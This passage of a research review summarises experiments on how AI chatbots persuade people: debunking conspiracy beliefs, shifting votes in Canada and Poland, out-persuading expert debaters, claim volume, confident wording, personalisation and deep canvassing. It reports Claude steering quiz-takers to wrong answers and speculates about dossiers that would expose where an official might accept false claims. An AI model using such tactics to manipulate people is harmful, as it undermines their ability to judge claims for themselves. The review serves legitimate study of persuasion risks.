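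The results for particular theories are consistent with this. Across the versions of both experiments that allowed evidence, belief that the moon landings were a hoax fell by about 21 points. Belief did not fall at all among the 17 people whose theories were about MKUltra, the CIA's real programme of mind-control experiments. With so few people, that could be chance, and the second experiment, which had a control group, found no reliable difference between topics. Still, nobody should expect facts to have the same advantage on a question such as how much freedom to trade for safety, where people can agree on the evidence and disagree about what to do.

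### The same ban in two elections

A single fact is less likely to settle a choice between political candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, run before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, explained why, and described what they thought of the candidates' positions. They then talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates (Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland).

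The outcome was candidate preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other). These two experiments had no neutral control group, so the effect is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's. If both AIs were equally persuasive, a 10-point gap would mean that each moved people about 5 points toward its candidate.

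| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| People in the standard version | 766 | 523 |
| People in the no-facts version | 764 | 539 |
| Gap in the standard version | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Loss when facts were banned (95% interval) | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |
| Gap that remained | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |

The ban removed more than half of the effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. Judging by the published standard errors, the remaining effect in Canada is well above zero, while the one in Poland could be due to chance. The team also removed other ingredients in Poland. The effect fell by 1.6 points when the AI ignored the person's views and background, and by 1.8 points when it had no detailed advice on how to persuade. Neither drop was distinguishable from zero, but each could have been as large as six points.

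The pattern was less consistent for voting intentions. In Canada, banning facts removed most of the effect on intentions to vote for Poilievre, but the smaller reduction for Carney could have been due to chance. In Poland, the ban did not reliably change whom people said they would support in the first round.

Sample messages show how little the models could say without facts. In one, the AI compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener. In another, the AI praised Poilievre for charting a new course, also through turbulent waters. A metaphor that fits both candidates gives a voter no reason to prefer either. The ban also didn't keep out every factual claim, since the message about Carney still mentioned his experience and proven track record.

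These election experiments show that facts also matter for persuasion on topics other than conspiracy theories. But they confirm the conspiracy findings less independently than they seem to, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on both sets of experiments, and the two teams' no-facts instructions share much of their wording.

### What else the ban took away

Both sets of instructions banned reasoning as well as facts, so an AI could not point out a contradiction, offer a more ordinary explanation, or properly answer questions. One participant in the conspiracy experiment complained that the AI kept returning to its own message instead of addressing what they had asked. People may have rejected the no-facts AI partly because it seemed evasive, as would any speaker who disagreed with them and refused to explain why.

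The stories and appeals may also have been weak. The no-facts conspiracy conversations all came from an early 2024 GPT-4 model, and its instructions only ruled out the alternatives, without asking for good stories. A newer model, or one with careful instructions on how to tell a moving story, might do better than 3.8 points.

The UK experiment gives a reason to distinguish facts from reasoning. The deep-canvassing LLM made very few checkable claims but was free to give reasons, and it had nearly two thirds of the effect of the information instruction. In the conspiracy and election experiments, where the AI could use neither facts nor reasons, a much smaller share of the effect remained. The studies differ in their subjects, scales and comparison groups, so this contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that people respond to reasons, and that checkable facts are one way of supplying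 them. None of these experiments tested that idea directly, which would require an AI that can reason freely but cannot cite specific facts.

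## Is it the number of claims that matters, or something that comes with it?

An LLM that argues with facts also writes far more than a person could in the same time. Its persuasiveness may come from the claims themselves or from the length, speed or air of expertise that comes with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with skilled human persuaders and then slowed some of the LLMs to human speed.

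### AI against debaters and canvassers

Three of the study's four experiments measured opinions. Paid online participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals, then had a typed conversation with an LLM or a human, without knowing which. The typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The LLMs, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had the information instruction that did best in the 2025 experiment. The control group chatted with an LLM about something neutral. (The fourth experiment measured donations to charity, and AI did better there too.)

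The team recruited four kinds of human persuader:

- ordinary people recruited on Prolific
- the top tenth or so of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament
- debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions
- canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

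The debaters voted on which ten proposals everyone would argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best performers in every group except the ordinary people could win up to £1,000.

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

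| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the LLMs in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across all three experiments. Using only the LLMs in the same experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, although the debaters' own gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

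The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

But the format favoured the AI. Debaters, who train to speak, had to type. To keep out AI-generated text, the team disabled pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The human persuaders were also talking to strangers, so the results are weak evidence about a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts.

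### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The LLMs wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. In the second experiment, the team held some of the LLMs to roughly the debaters' speed and length, with an average delay of 92 seconds and a target of 51 words.

LLMs follow length instructions only loosely, so the team adjusted each model's target every day to bring its overall average back to the intended length. For instance, if a model's messages had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its next target would have been 41. The slowed LLMs' messages averaged 55 words by the end.

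Slowing the AI reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), which eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The remaining difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had almost as many turns, averaging 6.4 compared with 6.5 at full speed, but the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The team then looked at 13 conditions from the first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims in a condition predicted its persuasive effect, accounting for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). This calculation used a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40.

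The fit was about as close among the human conditions alone, but those two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders, and four points can easily fall near a line. A more informative regression on individual conversations showed no reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI after adjustment for the number of claims. When the team included both the number of claims and the number of words in a regression, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

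### What else the slowdown changed

The slowdown is better evidence than the correlations because the team assigned it at random. But it reduced the number of words as well as claims, and it made people wait.

Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings, given after the conversation, of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while the AI seemed more human by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the slowdown worked mainly by removing information. The ratings fit that explanation, but feeling understood and enjoyment each fell by more than half as much as the informational ratings. People may also have rated the arguments as weaker because they had not been persuaded.

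The delay between messages is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because someone who has a minute and a half between short messages can think of objections, while someone facing 300 words at once may not get round to it. The team raises this possibility too. If it were the main explanation, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders, but a follow-up months later found no sign of that. The experiment imposed the delay and the word limit together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing one AI that sent short messages instantly and another that sent long ones slowly would have separated the two effects.

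The coached debaters' results are the hardest to explain by the number of claims. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI, which wrote messages of similar length at a similar pace, made about 12 claims but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

A rough calculation shows how large this discrepancy is. The slowdown cut claims from 37 to 12, which is about 1.6 halvings, and cost 4.2 points:

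4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per halving.

The debaters made 4.6 claims to the slowed AI's 12, which is another 1.4 halvings, so they should have trailed it by about 3.6 points, but they didn't trail at all. Perhaps they chose better claims, or made good points that were too general for a fact-checker to count. The amount of argument may also matter more than the number of checkable facts in it.

The human persuaders also reported that in 71% of their conversations, they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. So these tactics did not make up for a shortage of information. But the fact-led conversations did no better either, which is surprising if facts are what persuade. A person typing 54 words at a time may be unable to fit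 in enough facts for the choice to matter. The persuaders also picked their own tactics, and may have turned to facts when a conversation was going badly.

### Why would more claims persuade more?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each has different implications for someone who knows the subject and can check what the AI tells them.

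The simplest explanation is that each claim persuades a little. A person hears that a lower speed limit reduces deaths, then that it costs little, then that other cities have kept their lower limits, and each fact shifts their view slightly. If so, someone who knows the subject should be persuaded less, because they already know some of the facts and will reject others as false or irrelevant. But they should still respond to accurate claims that are new to them.

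Another possibility is that most claims do nothing, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. Suppose that each claim has a 10% chance of being that one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37. Tripling the claims raises the chance of success by only about a third. The real effects rose by a similar proportion, from roughly 10 points to 14. That is no proof, because the 10% is made up and the other explanations can also produce diminishing returns. If this explanation is right, an informed target is harder to persuade because they have probably heard the best arguments before. But they are not immune, since a single good point that they had missed could change their mind. They would also have an easier job of checking, because they would only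 need to verify the claim that had moved them.

The remaining explanation is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the arguments. This would hardly work on people who know the subject well enough to judge the arguments themselves.

The 1984 experiment on tuition fees tested this last idea, and so did another that Petty and Cacioppo published the same year. In the second, students read an editorial in favour of a new campus policy. According to the Rotman School of Management, the researchers varied whether the editorial contained three arguments or nine, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the policy would affect the students. As in the tuition experiment, the number of arguments influenced students who would not be affected, and nine persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

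The Japanese summary *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* describes a study in which students read an editorial about a graduation exam that would begin either the following year or in ten years. Unlike students with nothing at stake, those who would face the exam soon found the editorial more persuasive when it had more strong arguments and less persuasive when it had more weak ones. An AI that pads its case with poor claims should therefore persuade a careful reader less than one that leaves them out.

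Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that highly involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while the speaker's likability made no difference to them. A larger number of arguments can therefore also persuade people who are paying attention to the content. But *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later study that tried to create stronger involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. The study compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect of the number.

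The environmental study by Wood and colleagues shows that a cue can impress people without changing their minds. Readers of the longer interview rated the speaker as more expert regardless of how much they knew about the subject, but only the least knowledgeable moved further towards the speaker's position. The better-informed readers apparently noticed the cue but relied on their own assessment of the arguments.

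Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with an LLM, varying the number and quality of its claims separately for people who know a subject well and people who don't. In the expert study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile for knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This hints that the lead didn't come entirely from people being impressed by the number of claims, because knowledge should then have reduced it more. But a survey participant at the 75th percentile is still far from an expert.

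### Is it confident wording instead?

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that an LLM's advantage may come partly from sounding certain. Their participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

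People chose the answer Claude supported 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. It also wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14.

To find out why Claude did better, the team measured five features of the text: length, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximisers such as "completely", which express the highest degree. They then included all five in one mediation analysis. Maximisers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.7, and were the only feature whose contribution could be distinguished from zero.

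That makes confident wording the best-supported of the five explanations, but it accounts for only a small part of the 7.9-point lead in this analysis. The estimate for length was much larger, at 4.8 points, but also much less precise (−1.4 to 10.9). The team didn't count factual claims, so the estimate for length may partly reflect the number of claims. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used maximisers more often than Claude but had no reliable overall advantage over humans, which complicates the case for confident wording. Liu and colleagues warn that they counted words without regard to context, and that maximisers may simply occur alongside something else they did not measure.

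Hackenburg and colleagues checked the idea in their own conversations and found that the AI used fewer maximisers and boosters than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead, so confident wording can't explain why it beat the debaters. Such wording may still matter in a trivia quiz, where there is often little evidence to offer and a partner's certainty is one of the few things to go on.

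Sounding certain can also make an AI less persuasive once people catch a mistake. Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Some participants remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, the rate at which people followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after). The people who resisted may have been more sceptical to begin with, but that would presumably have lowered the rate for human persuaders too. An informed person would catch such mistakes sooner and would have reason to discount whatever the AI said next.

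### Fewer claims at no visible cost

One of the conspiracy experiments seems to contradict the idea that more claims persuade more. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to be concise, its claims fell from 26.2 per conversation to 17.7, yet it reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard version, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

How serious the conflict is depends on how much each claim adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimate was 0.30 points per claim, so losing 8.5 claims should have reduced persuasion by just over 2.5 points, which is outside the interval. But that calculation assumes that the thirtieth claim adds as much as the third. The slowdown suggests otherwise, because the AI made 25 fewer claims and persuasion fell by only 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim.

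On the logarithmic scale, the drop from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is a little over half a halving:

0.57 × 2.6 ≈ 1.5 points.

That prediction is at the edge of the interval, so the concise result counts somewhat against the logarithmic version but doesn't refute it. The figure of 2.6 is probably too high, because it attributes the slowdown's whole effect to the drop in claims, even though the AI also became slower. In the last part of the 2025 experiment, the information instruction produced five times as many claims as the plain one and gained 2.8 points, which is only about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate the concise AI would have lost 0.7 points, far too little for the conspiracy experiment to detect.

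The second conspiracy experiment fits the logarithmic scale better. Its single message contained 19 claims, compared with 43 in the full conversation. The predicted loss at the higher rate is about 3 points, and the actual loss was 2.8. The match could be a coincidence, since the single message removed the back-and-forth as well as some of the claims.

Brevity may also have reduced persuasion so little because the AI in the conspiracy experiments had read each participant's reasons before it wrote anything. It could start with the evidence most likely to matter to that person, and when told to be brief, it mostly dropped the pleasantries. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. This fits the idea that a long list of claims persuades because it is more likely to include the one that matters to the person. An AI that already knows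 the person's reasons needs fewer claims to find it.

These comparisons are imperfect because the studies did not count the same things. The 2025 count excluded claims that were obvious or widely known. The conspiracy count excluded opinions, advice and general rhetoric, but about a quarter of the claims it included were background that did not help settle the question, such as that Kennedy and Oswald were taken to the same hospital. Fewer than half were specific empirical claims, so a standard conversation contains about 26 claims if all of them are counted, but 12.5 if only the specific empirical ones are. The expert study used yet another automated system to count claims.

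A figure such as 0.30 points per claim can't be applied to another study that counts claims differently. The effect per doubling of claims is safer to compare, because a counting method that consistently finds half as many claims still gives the same ratio between two conversations. But the ratio can change if one method leaves out a kind of claim that an AI drops first when it answers briefly.

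## Does fitting the message to the person help?

Researchers use the word "personalisation" for tailored counterarguments, for messages adapted to a profile, and for a model's memory of earlier conversations. With a memory, an LLM arguing for the 20-mile-an-hour limit might draw on a cycling accident the person mentioned last month. A model can directly answer an objection the person has stated, but with only a profile it has to guess from what similar people tend to object to.

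The conspiracy experiments used tailored counterarguments throughout, and even the single message in *Just the Facts* replied to reasons the person had written down. This tailoring probably helped persuade people, but nobody knows how much. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out that every treatment conversation in the 2024 conspiracy experiments was personalised, so there was no untailored conversation for comparison. The Polish election experiment did include an untailored version, but its result was too imprecise to show whether tailoring helps.

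### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Most of the dispute is about using people's profiles to tailor messages. It goes back to the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. This kind of microtargeting takes a lot of work when people write the messages, but an LLM can write a different one for every voter at almost no cost.

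Early experiments seemed to show that fitting the message to the person helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit different personalities and political outlooks. In one of their studies, people rated political messages that matched their own ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. With each standard deviation increase in a person's liberalism, the amount they would give a politician with a liberal message, out of $100, rose by about $2 relative to one with a conservative message.

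However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in recent experiments, ratings of how persuasive a message seemed did not always match changes in opinion. The comparison also overstates the benefit of using a profile, because it sets a message that suits the reader against one written for somebody with opposite views, whereas a campaign with no data on a voter would send its best general message.

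In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested three kinds of message and measured readers' opinions. GPT-4 wrote the 200-word messages on four issues. Some messages drew on up to nine of the reader's real attributes, some on false ones, and the rest used no personal data.

| Message | Average effect on the four issues, in points | Effect on support for NATO, in points |
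|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Generic | 6.2 | 8.4 |

On NATO, the generic message was more persuasive than both tailored messages. The accurately tailored message was nearly six times as persuasive as the inaccurately tailored one, so comparing only those two would make tailoring look effective. Averaged over the four issues, the accurately tailored messages did not differ reliably from the generic or inaccurately tailored ones. Each extra personal attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

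Charity appeals show a similar pattern. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both studies, while correctly personalised ones raised more money than generic ones in only one. Personalising a message wrongly seems to do harm more reliably than personalising it correctly helps.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for their result. The best argument for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a particular group believes, or write for a stereotype, such as a typical Democrat. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that many people don't care much about their demographic traits, and that a message fitted to their personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that one null result with one model does not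 show that AI personalisation cannot work.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

The best-known positive result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold ten-minute typed debates against either GPT-4 or another participant, with sides assigned at random, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

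The table compares the other opponents with a human who had no such data. The figures show how much higher or lower the odds were that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

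It is easy to mistake the 81.2% for the gain from personalisation, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it that way. But the figure also includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human. To isolate the profile, one has to divide the odds for GPT-4 with a profile by the odds for GPT-4 without one:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49.

The profile therefore raised the odds by about 49%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. In an *Author Correction* (September 2026), they recalculated the P value as 0.07 and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 did much better with a profile than without one.

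The estimate is still large, and with 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain, but it isn't clear evidence of one. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because this was the only one of its twelve comparisons in which the AI used personal data.

If the gain is real, the debate format may partly explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage. Choosing the right argument matters more when an AI has room for only one than when it can make 37 claims in a conversation. This is a guess, and their style analysis found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same way with or without the profile.

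### Larger samples, smaller gains

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in which GPT-4 tried to shift Americans' opinions, one on immigration (1,862 people) and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, some read one customised using their earlier survey answers, and others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. All the treatments moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the customised message was not clearly better than the generic one.

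Argyle and colleagues also examined what customisation had changed. A program that maps texts by similarity put the customised and generic messages in separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when GPT-4o reduced each message to one sentence stating its main argument. The researchers wanted this overlap because it meant that neither group received better arguments than the other. But it also means that GPT-4 mostly presented the same argument differently to different people. If a profile is useful because it shows which argument will matter to someone, this experiment did little to test that benefit.

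The largest test is the UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tried three methods:

- In study 1, the model's instructions included the participant's first rating and the reasons they had written for it.
- In study 2, the team trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, reasons and nine other facts. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue.
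- In studies 2 and 3, the reward model that chose among draft replies had all the same information in a random half of conversations.

In the pooled results for all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than a point in any study, whereas the instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Every method supplied the person's reasons, and two also supplied demographic data, so the result can't show what a demographic profile adds by itself.

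An effect this small explains why smaller studies disagree. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. The number of people an experiment needs grows with the square of the precision it aims for, so finding a difference of 0.43 points would take about

(2 ÷ 0.43)² ≈ 22

times as many people, or some 40,000 per experiment. In a study of a few hundred, chance can easily produce a large gain or none at all.

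How much a profile can help depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Imagine two equally large groups, parents and pensioners, and two arguments for the speed limit, one about safety and one about noise. If the safety argument moves parents by 10 points and pensioners by 4, and the noise argument does the reverse, then sending everyone the same argument moves people by 7 points on average, while sending each group the argument that works better on it moves them by 10. If the safety argument moves both groups by 10 points and the noise argument moves both by 6, matching adds nothing, because the safety argument is best for everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that political persuasion is closer to the second case.

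In conversations, the gain may also be small because people state their objections anyway, so an LLM without advance information soon catches up. This can't be the whole explanation, because profiles also failed to help in single messages, where readers couldn't reply. But those messages drew mainly on demographic and political traits. A better test of tailored counterarguments would give half the participants a single message answering their own written reasons and the other half a single message making the best general case. None of these experiments made that comparison.

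### Tailoring that people can see

A model can also keep the same argument but explain it in terms familiar to the listener. Yazan and colleagues call this contextualisation. They told 407 British adults about a fictional city, Harborview, that was considering a flood barrier. A group of experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and how confident they were in the experts. They then questioned an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

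Every assistant used the same prepared counterarguments, but the contextualised ones also said they would explain the issue in terms of the person's work, studies or hobbies, and added matching analogies. For example, an assistant talking to a nurse might have compared the flood budget to staffing a ward. The team also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm. The warm assistants used greetings, praise and emojis.

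| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 11.5 | 6.7 to 16.3 |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 | −0.2 to 9.0 |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.0 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 | 3.5 to 12.9 |

The plain assistant did best. After adjustment for differences between the groups, contextualisation made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive, with an interval from 1.0 to 14.2. It made the warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, but this increase could be due to chance.

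One explanation is dilution, in which irrelevant material can weaken the impression that a good argument makes. The personal references made each answer about 21 words longer but added nothing about the budget. People may also have noticed that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Participants in the contextualised groups knew beforehand that it would use their background, and it then said openly that it was doing so. Neither idea explains why contextualisation did no harm when the assistant was warm. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal remarks suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

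Each group had about 100 people, so these differences need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. There was also no group without a persuasive assistant, so the falls in confidence are not persuasive effects in the usual sense. Decisions hardly varied between assistants, with 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejecting it afterwards. The experiment is still useful because the arguments were identical and the participants had no earlier opinion of the project. Under those conditions, presenting the arguments in a familiar way gave an already effective assistant no advantage.

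### An AI that remembers

Commercial chatbots now store what users tell them, so a persuader could in principle learn about someone over months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined a five-day version of this. Each day, 992 people talked to an LLM about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. The model had summaries of the previous conversations for one group, a summary of a long survey about the person for another, and no personal information for the control group.

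People rated both personalised models as knowing them much better, yet felt no closer to them than the control group did to theirs. They were also no more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The model with a memory had nothing to remember at that point, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off. The gap narrowed over the week, at least for the model with the survey data.

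Memory may matter more for the personal information it helps a model collect. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the remembering model than with the control model, although this result was exploratory and the average difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The study measured advice-taking and closeness, and the model wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a position, so the results provide little evidence about whether a persuader with a long memory would change more minds.

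### What a dossier on one official might add

Profiles in these experiments usually contained six to nine survey answers. Someone trying to influence a minister or a regulator could give an LLM far more: speeches, votes, interviews, old articles, the names of advisers. Much of this would reveal the official's own reasons, which the model could only guess at from demographic data. The model could then prepare tailored counterarguments before making contact. This would help most when the model could not learn the official's objections by asking, either because the official is guarded or because they will read one letter and never reply.

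Some research suggests that richer information could help. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, proposes that using a broad profile of someone will shift their opinion more than using their last stated view, but leaves this as a hypothesis. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that searches a Reddit user's past posts, writes a profile from the relevant ones and predicts whether a given comment will change that user's mind. The characteristics that helped with prediction varied from one discussion to the next, which suggests that a fixed list such as age, party and education leaves out much of what matters. However, a system that can predict which comments will persuade someone may not be able to write persuasive ones.

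None of the experiments described here gave a persuasive LLM a dossier of this kind, on an official or anyone else. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore a poor guide to a dossier's effect, which could be larger or smaller. A dossier might reveal a sound argument that an official has never considered, which could sway even someone who checks every claim. It might also show which subjects they know least about, where they would be more likely to accept a false claim. But officials know their own record best, and a letter that gets it wrong could do worse than a generic one.

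## Do warmth, listening and flattery change minds?

The case for rapport rests largely on experiments with deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen to people on their doorsteps and swap stories with them. Kalla and Broockman (2020) argue in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* that people resist persuasion partly because changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake, or would make them feel manipulated. If a canvasser listens with interest and doesn't criticise them, they have less to defend. Stories may help too, because it is harder to argue with what happened to someone than with a general claim.

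### Deep canvassing on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman ran three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters. In the first, which concerned unauthorised immigrants, the full conversation went roughly like this:

1. The canvasser asked for the voter's view of a policy and what they saw as the considerations on each side.
2. The two exchanged experiences of immigrants they knew. Canvassers who were immigrants talked about themselves.
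3. The canvasser asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion when they really needed it.
4. Without criticising anything hostile the voter had said, the canvasser asked questions that invited them to draw their own conclusions from these stories.
5. The canvasser corrected common misconceptions, argued for more inclusive policies, and asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

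Another group of voters had a shorter conversation, with the same corrections and arguments but no exchange of stories. A placebo group had a one-minute chat about something else. Voters gave their opinions in online surveys that did not mention the canvassing, and the last survey took place three to six months later.

The full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average. On a 100-point scale where opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 2 points. The average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These figures include everyone who came to the door and confirmed their name, even if they then refused to talk, so the effect on people who had the conversation was larger. The abbreviated conversation had no detectable effect. In the other two experiments, which were about transgender people, the effect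 was 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by phone.

The immigration experiment shows that something in the exchange mattered, but not whether it was the listening or the stories, because the abbreviated conversation left out both. The abbreviated conversation also took 5 minutes, compared with 11 for the full one, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

### Listening without the story

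*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans, again about unauthorised immigration. The experiment randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening.

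The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the effects were still present five weeks later. It worked just as well without the listening. People thought better of a canvasser who listened and thought harder about the conversation, but they were no more persuaded. This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, in which harder thinking helps a persuader only if the arguments are strong.

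The result casts doubt on whether listening made deep canvassing work, even though two of the researchers had developed the evidence for the method. It doesn't fully settle the question, because the canvassers in the video experiment listened to people's opinions, while those on the doorstep also asked voters for stories from their own lives. Remembering a time when someone was kind to them may persuade people in a way that an attentive listener does not.

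### Can an LLM listen its way to agreement?

In the UK experiment, the LLM instructed to imitate deep canvassing ranked last, perhaps partly because asking questions leaves fewer messages for argument. If an LLM uses its first three messages to ask questions, someone who leaves after the fourth has read only one message of argument.

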